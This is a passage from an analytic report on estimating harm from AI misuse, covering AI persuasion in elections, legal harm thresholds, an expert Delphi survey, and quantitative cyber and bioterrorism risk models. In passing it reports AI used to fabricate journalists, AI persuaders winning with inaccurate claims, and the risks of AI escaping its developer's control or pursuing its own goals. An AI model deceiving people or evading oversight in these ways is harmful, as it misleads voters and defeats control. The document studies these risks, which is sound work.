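An election can fail because officials exclude voters or miscount votes, or because voters act on false information. Courts can lose their independence or rely on fabricated evidence. A free press can lose its readers' trust or unknowingly publish propaganda. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets.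 Legitimate outlets published some of them. Investigators can count such stories, but the count doesn't show how many readers believed them or came to trust the outlets less.

Several organisations publish indicators of how well institutions work. The best known come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks several experts per country to answer detailed questions and combines their answers into annual indices, most of which run from 0 to 1. Separate indices measure clean elections, judicial constraints on the government, and freedom of expression. Surveys of public trust and rankings of press freedom measure some of the same things.

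These indicators can show that a country's institutions are getting worse, but they are poorly suited to measuring the effect of one AI campaign. They describe a whole country over a year, during which the government may also have dismissed judges or closed newspapers. A fall in trust is also hard to interpret, because it is a harm when false stories make voters distrust a fair count but not when voters learn that a count was rigged.

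### From a persuasive message to a damaged institution

For the election scenario, an analyst has to trace the steps from a model's skill at persuasion to a loss of this kind. The evidence is good for the early steps but poor for the later ones.

| Step | Available evidence | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| People see the message and pay attention | Counts of posts and views | Partly measured |
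| It changes their opinions | Randomised experiments | Measured |
| The change lasts until they vote | Follow-up surveys | Measured for some opinions |
| They vote differently, or vote when they would have stayed at home | Petitions, donations, statements about voting | Mostly assumed |
| Enough votes change to alter the result | Election results, with no comparison group | Assumed |
| The institution suffers lasting damage | Expert opinion and national indices | Assumed |

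The strongest evidence of persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, including former world champions in debating, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The humans had cash incentives, and the debaters could choose the issues and prepare. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

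The models' advantage seems to come from volume. A model's typical reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner had made things up. For an institution that depends on informed voters, this is probably more worrying than the size of the effect.

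The effect fades over time. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or to repeat them, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repetition preserves the effect.

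Experiments during real election campaigns have found smaller or more varied effects. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations about the leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American conversations moved people by about two points on a 100-point scale of preference. Across this study and a related one, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of ten points or more among opposition voters in many cases. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising changes the vote choice of less than one person in a hundred, but a change on a preference scale is not the same as a change of vote. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants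 knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in an ordinary campaign is uncertain.

#### From opinions to votes

People can change their minds without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and strategy. With so few combinations, a true correlation of 0.5 is still plausible, so the result is a reason not to assume a close link, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

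In the experiments, conversations also changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased petition signing mostly among those who did. If voting works the same way, AI may influence an election more by getting supporters to the polls than by winning over opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute, so the result may not carry over to voting.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran an experiment on charitable giving in which participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not apply to higher-stakes decisions, such as how to vote.

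In one experiment, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot for questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures, while others used an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether they said they voted or which way. Because it was designed to inform people rather than persuade them, this result does not show that a partisan chatbot would fail to influence voting. The experiment also shows that contact with AI can leave voters better informed, and an analyst should not count that effect as harm.

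#### Reach, results and trust

Researchers usually pay participants to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its own. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes research which found that persuading a voter by chatbot cost $48 to $75, against $100 by traditional methods, but that the traditional methods were easier to expand. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Voters also consult AI on their own. In a survey cited by The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five respondents planned to use it to research a race on their ballot.

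Covert campaigns seem to have more trouble finding an audience. Cyabra, which monitors social media, studied six races in the 2026 American midterms and judged that about one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. Yet UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X. Cyabra sells this monitoring, and its classification of accounts is hard to check, but the gap between posts and views illustrates why counting posts can exaggerate the harm.

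Suppose a state has a million voters, and a campaign's chatbot completes conversations with 20,000 people there. If 2 per cent of those people switch to its candidate from the only rival, the margin changes by 800 votes, because each of the 400 switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. This would decide the election only if the margin were otherwise below 0.08 percentage points. If the rival had an equally effective chatbot, the two effects might largely cancel out.

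The midterm results don't show how much AI mattered. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports at least $187 million of spending on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90 per cent of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists judged that the advertisements had not swayed voters. They may be right, but the losses don't prove it, because a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the advertisements. Many of the advertisements were also deliberately absurd, so any failure is weak evidence about what a persuasive conversation could do.

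Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* suggest that the real damage may be deeper division and less trust. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for these midterms. An analyst who finds no effect on votes should not simply claim that the harm was to trust instead, because that claim is harder to disprove. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that researchers and policy experts who met just before the midterms left open basic questions about AI's effectiveness in elections.

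### Which harms count in law

Legislators have to decide which of these losses will trigger a developer's duties. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The Act's best-known threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, determines which models are presumed to be among the most capable, but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

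California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for harm. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

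New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the law's threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and adopted its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

| Recipient | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
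| People | Public health, safety and fundamental rights, with no minimum number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident |
| Economic assets | Effects on the EU market, with no minimum sum | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident |
| Democratic institutions | Included through fundamental rights and society as a whole | Not included |
| Main omissions | Harm that cannot spread at scale, and most harm outside the EU | Discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to elections, and many small losses |

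Each successful attack in the earlier ransomware example cost $0.8 million, far below the threshold in the American laws. Even 2,000 such attacks, costing $1.6 billion in total, would not meet it unless a court treated them as one incident. The provision on cyber attacks also would not apply if a gang directed the attacks itself, because it covers only cases where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The biological scenario fits these laws much better, if the attack is large enough.

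A clear threshold helps developers know what they have to prepare for. The European definition can cover damage to an election, but it leaves more room for dispute about whether a given risk is large enough to count. Laws on fraud, negligence and elections still apply to harm below the thresholds. But a developer that based its risk assessment only on the American definitions could leave out harm to democratic institutions.

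### What 272 experts meant by catastrophe

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used a broader definition. For each risk they knew about, its experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The levels covered ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. Mental health had no area of its own. Harm was catastrophic if it reached the top level in any area, so global democratic collapse counted as well as the deaths and financial losses mentioned earlier.

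The experts made one set of estimates for "business as usual", with no new precautions specific to AI, and another for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe over the five years to 2030 for some of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
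| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. The estimates therefore show that the panel expected mitigations to help, but not which ones.

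These numbers are much higher than some other forecasts. The panel in the epidemic study gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, or about 1.5 per cent over five years at the same rate. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyber attacks is 14 times that five-year figure. It covers far more kinds of event and harm, but its threshold for deaths is ten times higher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

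#### Exposure and sensitivity

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much a group's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much the group would be harmed if the hazard occurred. A bank that uses AI throughout its business but can switch to manual checks has high exposure and lower sensitivity. A family that relies on one benefit, paid or withheld by an algorithm, is high on both. Instead of using Murray's list, some risk analysts treat exposure and vulnerability as basic parts of every risk.

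The experts rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable groups, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. Among economic sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

The definition of exposure works better for accidents than for attacks. Someone who has never used AI, and whose employer doesn't use it, can still catch an engineered disease or lose money when a gang uses a model to attack their bank. The study also collected only one rating for vulnerability as a whole, so a government can't tell from a high score whether to reduce people's contact with AI or help them withstand its failures. Democratic institutions are hard to find in the results because the study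 put courts and elected offices under public administration, and publishing and broadcasting under information.

### Can different harms share a unit?

A government choosing between protecting hospitals and protecting elections has to compare different kinds of losses. It usually compares them in money because the costs of protection are already in money. Economists value a reduction in the risk of death by looking at what people will pay for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government departments use values of roughly this size.

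The method is useful for small risks spread across many people, such as those from road traffic. It is harder to defend when a few people face a large risk, or when the victims are too poor to pay much to avoid danger. It also offers no obvious way to value a fair election. An analyst could estimate how much economic growth a country would lose under a worse government, but most people would object to losing their vote even if the economy grew.

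Measuring harms on separate scales avoids putting a price on life or democracy. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and the Delphi study both allow this. But using one label, such as "severe", on several scales implies that some losses are comparable. The table shows the minimum financial loss for each level divided by the minimum number of deaths, and the same ratio for California's law.

| Threshold | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death | Harm to democracy at the same level |
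|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Delphi, "severe" | about 100 | $100 million | $1 million | Authoritarian takeover |
| Delphi, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | Global democratic collapse |
| California | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million | None |

The implied value of a life differs 200-fold between the Delphi study's catastrophic level and California's law, although nobody chose these figures as prices for a life and each Delphi level covers a wide range. An authoritarian takeover also gets the same rating as a $100 million loss, though few people would consider them equal. Saeri and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their financial scale also has a gap between severe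 and catastrophic, and a $50 billion loss falls into it.

Analysts can keep the harms separate and still make the trade-off explicit by working out what relative value would change the decision. Suppose two safeguards cost the same. The first would prevent two expected deaths and $5 million of damage, and the second would prevent $30 million of damage. The first is the better choice if preventing a death is worth more than $12.5 million. A government choosing between them only needs to judge whether the value is above or below that figure.

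The same calculation works for an institution if someone can estimate the probabilities. A $20 million safeguard that would reduce the chance of a stolen election from 2 to 1 per cent is worth buying if avoiding a stolen election is worth more than $2 billion. Many governments would readily accept that valuation. The estimated one-point reduction is the weaker part of the calculation, because researchers have not measured the steps between changing people's opinions and changing an election result.

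## How are the parts combined into an estimate of risk?

Once an analyst has chosen a unit for the harm, a simple estimate of the risk from misuse multiplies the four quantities listed earlier:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Expected harm is the average harm per year over many imagined years. If a scenario has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, its expected harm is $10 million a year, though the loss in any one year would be either nothing or $100 million.

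Murray and colleagues start from a more general equation with three terms: how often something sets off the chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For misuse, they divide the first term into actors and attempts, because AI can lead new people to attack and help existing attackers work faster.

The table shows where each of the six parts enters the equation, using the invented extortion figures worked through below.

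| Part | Terms it affects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Potentially all four | All four values rise when the gangs use AI |
| Actors | Number of actors | 20 gangs without AI, 25 with it |
| Incentives | Actors and attempts | Better prospects of profit attract five more gangs |
| Resources | Attempts and probability of success | Saved labour raises attempts from 50 to 70 per gang |
| Controls | Any of the four, depending on the control | A mail filter makes entry harder, and backups reduce the loss |
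| Harm recipients | Harm per success | Small firms that lose $400,000 each |

Because incentives, resources and controls have no term of their own, an analyst can easily forget them or count them twice. For example, a success rate may be based on records from firms that already train their staff to spot false messages. An analyst who then lowers the rate to allow for training has counted it twice.

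### An invented example, with and without AI

Twenty gangs each attack 50 small firms a year. An attack succeeds only if the gang completes five steps. AI helps with the first step and makes no difference to the other four.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Run malicious code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain wider access | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the important files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
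| Lock them | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole attack | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. This matters because gangs that complete one step tend to be better at the next. Suppose half the gangs have a 0.8 chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 0.2 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the true chance of completing both steps is 0.34, because most of the gangs that reach the second step are the skilled ones.

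AI also brings in five more gangs, lets each gang attack more often, and slightly increases the damage.

| Term | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $400,000 | $440,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $8 million | $23.1 million | 2.89 |

No term rises by more than half, yet the expected harm almost triples. The marginal risk is $15.1 million a year.

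Changing the terms one at a time accounts for only $10 million of this rise. On their own, the extra gangs would add $2 million, the extra attempts $3.2 million, the higher chance of success $4 million and the greater damage $0.8 million. The remaining $5.1 million comes from the changes acting together, as when the new gangs also attack more often.

Logarithms avoid this difficulty because they turn multiplication into addition. The share of each term is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the sum of the four logarithms:

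shareᵢ = ln rᵢ ÷ (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + ln r₃ + ln r₄).

This assigns about 21 per cent of the rise to the number of gangs, 32 per cent to attempts, 38 per cent to the chance of success and 9 per cent to the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides the rise in the same way, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change.

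The shares do not show how much harm a control would prevent. If a model's refusals brought the chance of entering the network back to 0.4, the expected harm would fall to $15.4 million. That would remove 51 per cent of the $15.1 million rise, although the chance of success has a share of only 38 per cent.

A stronger control that halved the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.015 would leave $11.55 million of expected harm. An attack would then be less likely to succeed than it was before AI, but expected harm would still be 44 per cent above the baseline because more gangs would be making more attempts. Returning to $8 million by lowering the chance of success alone would require a 65 per cent cut, to about 0.0104. A smaller cut might be enough if some gangs gave up as their prospects worsened.

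### How SaferAI chooses and builds its scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI published a six-step method for estimating risk, along with a report applying it to cyber attacks. The steps are to choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose evidence about AI's capabilities, use this evidence to estimate AI's effects, and combine the estimates.

Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of actor, target and vector from which to choose scenarios. That total matches RAND's five levels of attacker, the 16 critical sectors on the US government's list and seven types of attack (5 × 16 × 7). For the cyber report, the researchers grouped similar sectors and replaced some of the attack types, since some, such as "phishing", are only one step in a longer attack. They removed near-duplicates and kept nine scenarios.

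They also limited their selection to scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers appreciable help. A finding that AI increases the risk in most of the nine scenarios therefore can't show that it does so in most cyber attacks.

Next they divided each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access. They included a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Some preparatory work has to be finished before an attack can begin, so the researchers sometimes gave this work a 100 per cent chance of success and accounted for failures by lowering the number of attempts. They decided against modelling a typical company network in detail because there is little data on specific networks, and one network would not represent the variety of real ones.

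When a step can succeed in several ways, the model combines them with "gates". The results in the table assume two independent methods with success rates of 0.3 and 0.2.

| Gate | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both methods to succeed | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| OR | One success is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 |
| CHOICE | One success is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 0.3 if the attacker picks the better method, 0.25 if the pick is random |

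The gate determines how useful a control is. Completely blocking the first method reduces the AND result to zero, but under OR or CHOICE the attacker still has a 0.2 chance of succeeding with the second. None of the gates accounts for a method that the analyst hasn't thought of. Murray and colleagues explain that a model can include a "leak" term for such methods, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity.

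The number of steps is also a compromise. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test of AI and show more clearly where a defence would help. But a list of narrow steps may leave out unusual routes, which an expert who judges a whole stage at once can allow for. Errors can also build up across steps. If an expert estimates the probability of each of five steps 20 per cent too low, the product is 67 per cent too low.

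### From benchmark scores to a range of losses

The baseline describes attackers who have no AI, or have AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. SaferAI estimated it from records that mostly covered the previous two or three years, and an outside expert reviewed each model. Some attackers may already have used AI in that period, but the researchers assume that it made little difference, noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks on one of their benchmarks in 2024.

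To estimate the effect of better AI, the researchers use "key risk indicators", measurable quantities that serve as evidence for a value in the risk model. From about two dozen cyber benchmarks, they chose Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts what the value in the risk model would be if this were the hardest task an AI could reliably solve. They can then use a new AI model's score to estimate risk without questioning the experts again.

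The risk estimate depends heavily on how well the benchmark matches the step. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people), which is central to phishing. An expert estimating how a stronger model would affect phishing has to use the model's performance on code and puzzles to guess how well it would deceive people.

For each value, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and could revise them. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms required 50 such sets of answers from each expert. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about AI's effect on any step that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success. This loses little, because even perfect AI could raise such a chance by at most about 18 per cent in relative terms. Nine human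 experts gave the estimates for the small-firm model. For the wider set of scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cyber security specialists.

SaferAI puts all these estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to estimates such as the number of actors and the chance of completing each step, and from those estimates to the total harm.

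The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert and randomly draws a value for every term from that expert's estimated ranges. For the extortion example, one run might draw 18 gangs, 90 attempts, a 0.015 chance of success and $700,000 of damage, which comes to $17 million. The next might draw 30 gangs, 40 attempts, a 0.01 chance and $300,000, which comes to $3.6 million. After thousands of runs, the analyst can report the average and, for example, the share of runs that exceeded $40 million.

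Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be quicker, but it can give too low an answer. Best guesses tend to be the values people think most likely, and the average is higher when a quantity could turn out much larger than expected but only a little smaller. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution with the average

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6,

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If an expert thinks there are most likely 50 gangs but that there could be anywhere from 30 to 130, the average is 60, or 20 per cent above the best guess. If all four terms were skewed this much and varied independently, the average harm would be about twice the product of the best guesses.

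The resulting range describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm and leaves out chance variation from year to year. This variation may be modest for frequent extortion of small firms, but for a rare attack on a power station, the loss in a particular year could lie far outside the range even if the estimate was right.

### What the nine cyber models showed

The table lists the nine scenarios and the direction in which the estimated risk moved from the baseline when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. This AI could solve about 55 per cent of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5 per cent of those on BountyBench.

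| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Fraud through deceptive emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Breaking into networks to sell the access | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading online services with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
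| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against targets of interest to states | Lower |

Estimated risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios, which is unsurprising given how SaferAI chose them. The two falls are more surprising. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two possible explanations, one of which came from the AI estimators: AI tools of that period might have misled or slowed down skilled attackers. This isn't a very convincing reason for a lasting fall in risk, since a highly capable spy agency could stop using a tool that made its work worse.

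The other explanation is that the method can lower an average even when the best guess rises, because the AI estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, a best guess of 50 gangs with a range of 30 to 130 had an average of 60. If an estimator thinks AI will slightly increase the number of gangs, and so raises the best guess to 52 but gives a range of 42 to 62, the average falls to 52 and the model shows a decrease. The researchers believe that both causes contributed, so neither fall is good evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

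The number of actors, the chance of success or the damage could contribute most to the rise in one scenario and very little in another, but the number of attempts per actor never contributed most. The AI estimators' reasons included the greater risk of detection and the limited equipment of many groups. Defenders therefore can't just focus on the same factor for every kind of attack, though these results come mainly from the same few simulated experts, whose mistakes may affect several scenarios.

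SaferAI modelled large and small versions of two attacks to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms barely changed. For sabotage, the result depended on whether one counted attackers or successful attacks, because the number of attackers rose more for large facilities but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

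The researchers also estimated the risk from AI that could solve all the tasks on both benchmarks, which was substantially higher still. In the model of sabotage at large facilities, the estimators thought that the AI of October 2025 could not help much with sophisticated attacks on software, but that AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. They expected the risk to jump once AI overcame a particular bottleneck, rather than grow steadily. The October 2025 results are now a year old and predate much stronger models.

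The researchers published their numbers partly so that other experts could identify where they disagree. They describe the results as illustrative rather than as forecasts and warn against using the exact figures for decisions, which limits what a regulator can do with them. A rule that allowed no more than $10 million of expected yearly harm would accept the $8 million baseline in the extortion example and reject the $11.55 million left after the control, but errors in the estimates could easily reverse either decision.

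### A similar calculation for biological attacks

SaferAI could estimate its baseline for ransomware from a large number of past attacks, but Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI had almost none to work from in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and asks how much the risk would increase if AI reached two thresholds. The first, mentioned earlier, is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. The second is that an expert panel finds attack plans prepared with AI's help satisfactory.

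Righetti multiplies six terms: the number of people with enough money and education, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would overcome the other practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Motive, which this report counts under incentives, has its own term because Righetti starts with everyone who might be able to carry out an attack and then estimates how many would want to. SaferAI's equation starts with people who already carry out attacks.

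He makes separate estimates for three groups. Where the table gives two values, the first is without AI and the second is with AI that has reached both thresholds.

| Estimate | People with laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
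| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Without AI, about 20,000 people with PhDs would be capable of an attack (150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67), and they would make about 0.006 attempts a year. The other two groups add about 0.002. Righetti puts the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths at one in five, so the yearly risk is about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation with AI gives about 1.1 per cent. His simulation, which also accounts for the ranges around these values, gives 0.15 per cent without AI and 1.05 per cent with it.

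With AI, the number of capable people in the simulation rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people don't have PhDs, and Righetti thinks each of them is less likely to attack. On his central values, people with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but only about a fifth with it, when science and engineering graduates account for about 60 per cent. Checks on professional biologists might therefore cover most of the risk without AI but miss most of it with AI.

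Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would also double the willingness of people without PhDs to try. If their willingness stayed the same, the central values would give about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1. He lists this willingness and the chance that a pathogen would spread among the terms with the weakest evidence. The evidence is better for how many people have the right education and how many people epidemics kill.

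Righetti's equation has no term for attempts per actor. Instead, persistence affects the chance of success in the laboratory. He estimates, from case studies of terrorism and a survey of specialists, that about a third of those who would put in a month's work would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. An AI model that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore help few of those who start.

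#### How uncertain the biological estimate is

In the simulation, the baseline is 2,000 deaths a year and the figure with AI is 14,000. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, from 146 to 35,000 deaths without AI and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Many of the uncertainties, such as how many people an epidemic would kill, apply equally to both cases, so the heavy overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that AI may make no difference.

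Righetti calls these "expected" deaths, but the central figures are medians, the middle results of the simulation. A few very bad outcomes can make the average much higher than the median. If the baseline results follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the published interval quite well, the average is about four times the median, or more than 8,000 deaths a year. SaferAI's comparisons use averages, so a government that wanted to compare biological risk with cyber risk would first have to use the same kind of figure for both.

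Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and supplied their own. Their median for the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their median for deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates agree with Righetti's but are not fully independent of his, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his figures and reasoning. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, and for several terms one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

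The estimate depends on a capability that no trial had demonstrated when Righetti wrote, and the later laboratory trial with 153 novices did not demonstrate it either. Righetti also assumes that no new safeguards against misuse are added. His figures are estimates of what could happen at a given level of AI capability, not of the risk from any particular model.

### Using broad bands

With intervals this wide, a figure such as 1.05 per cent can seem more precise than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each covering about a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. The likelihood bands are ranges of odds, and the severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic harm. A ten-level matrix converts each pair of bands into a level of risk, and a workbook tool combines the results for all risks into a report card.

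This approach lets assessors consider more risks. SaferAI needed dozens of estimates for one kind of ransomware attack, and Murray and colleagues admit that the detail left them without a figure for total risk. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over detail, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for a developer that doesn't yet know which dangers its model poses, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

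The extortion example shows why. If each band covers a factor of ten, the $8 million baseline falls between $1 million and $10 million, and the $23.1 million with AI falls in the next band up. Halving the risk to $11.55 million leaves it in that same band, so the control would seem to achieve nothing. If the baseline had been $3 million, AI could have almost tripled it without moving it to a higher band.

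Bands can also exaggerate small disagreements. Righetti's estimate moves from the band between 0.1 and 1 per cent into the one above, while his reviewers' estimate of 0.6 per cent stays in the lower band, although the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two. A single band may be too narrow to express an assessor's uncertainty. Righetti's interval for the risk without AI runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, which covers parts of three bands, so choosing only the middle one would overstate his certainty.

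## Where do the estimates go wrong, and what do the six parts leave out?

Most of the numbers in SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyber attacks come from people's judgement, or from a language model's imitation of it. For the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, nine of the 43 cyber security experts SaferAI approached took part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes them as a convenience sample. Experts with strong views about AI may have been more willing to commit weeks of work, and the nine experts' answers don't show how the other 34 would have replied.

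### Human experts and AI estimators

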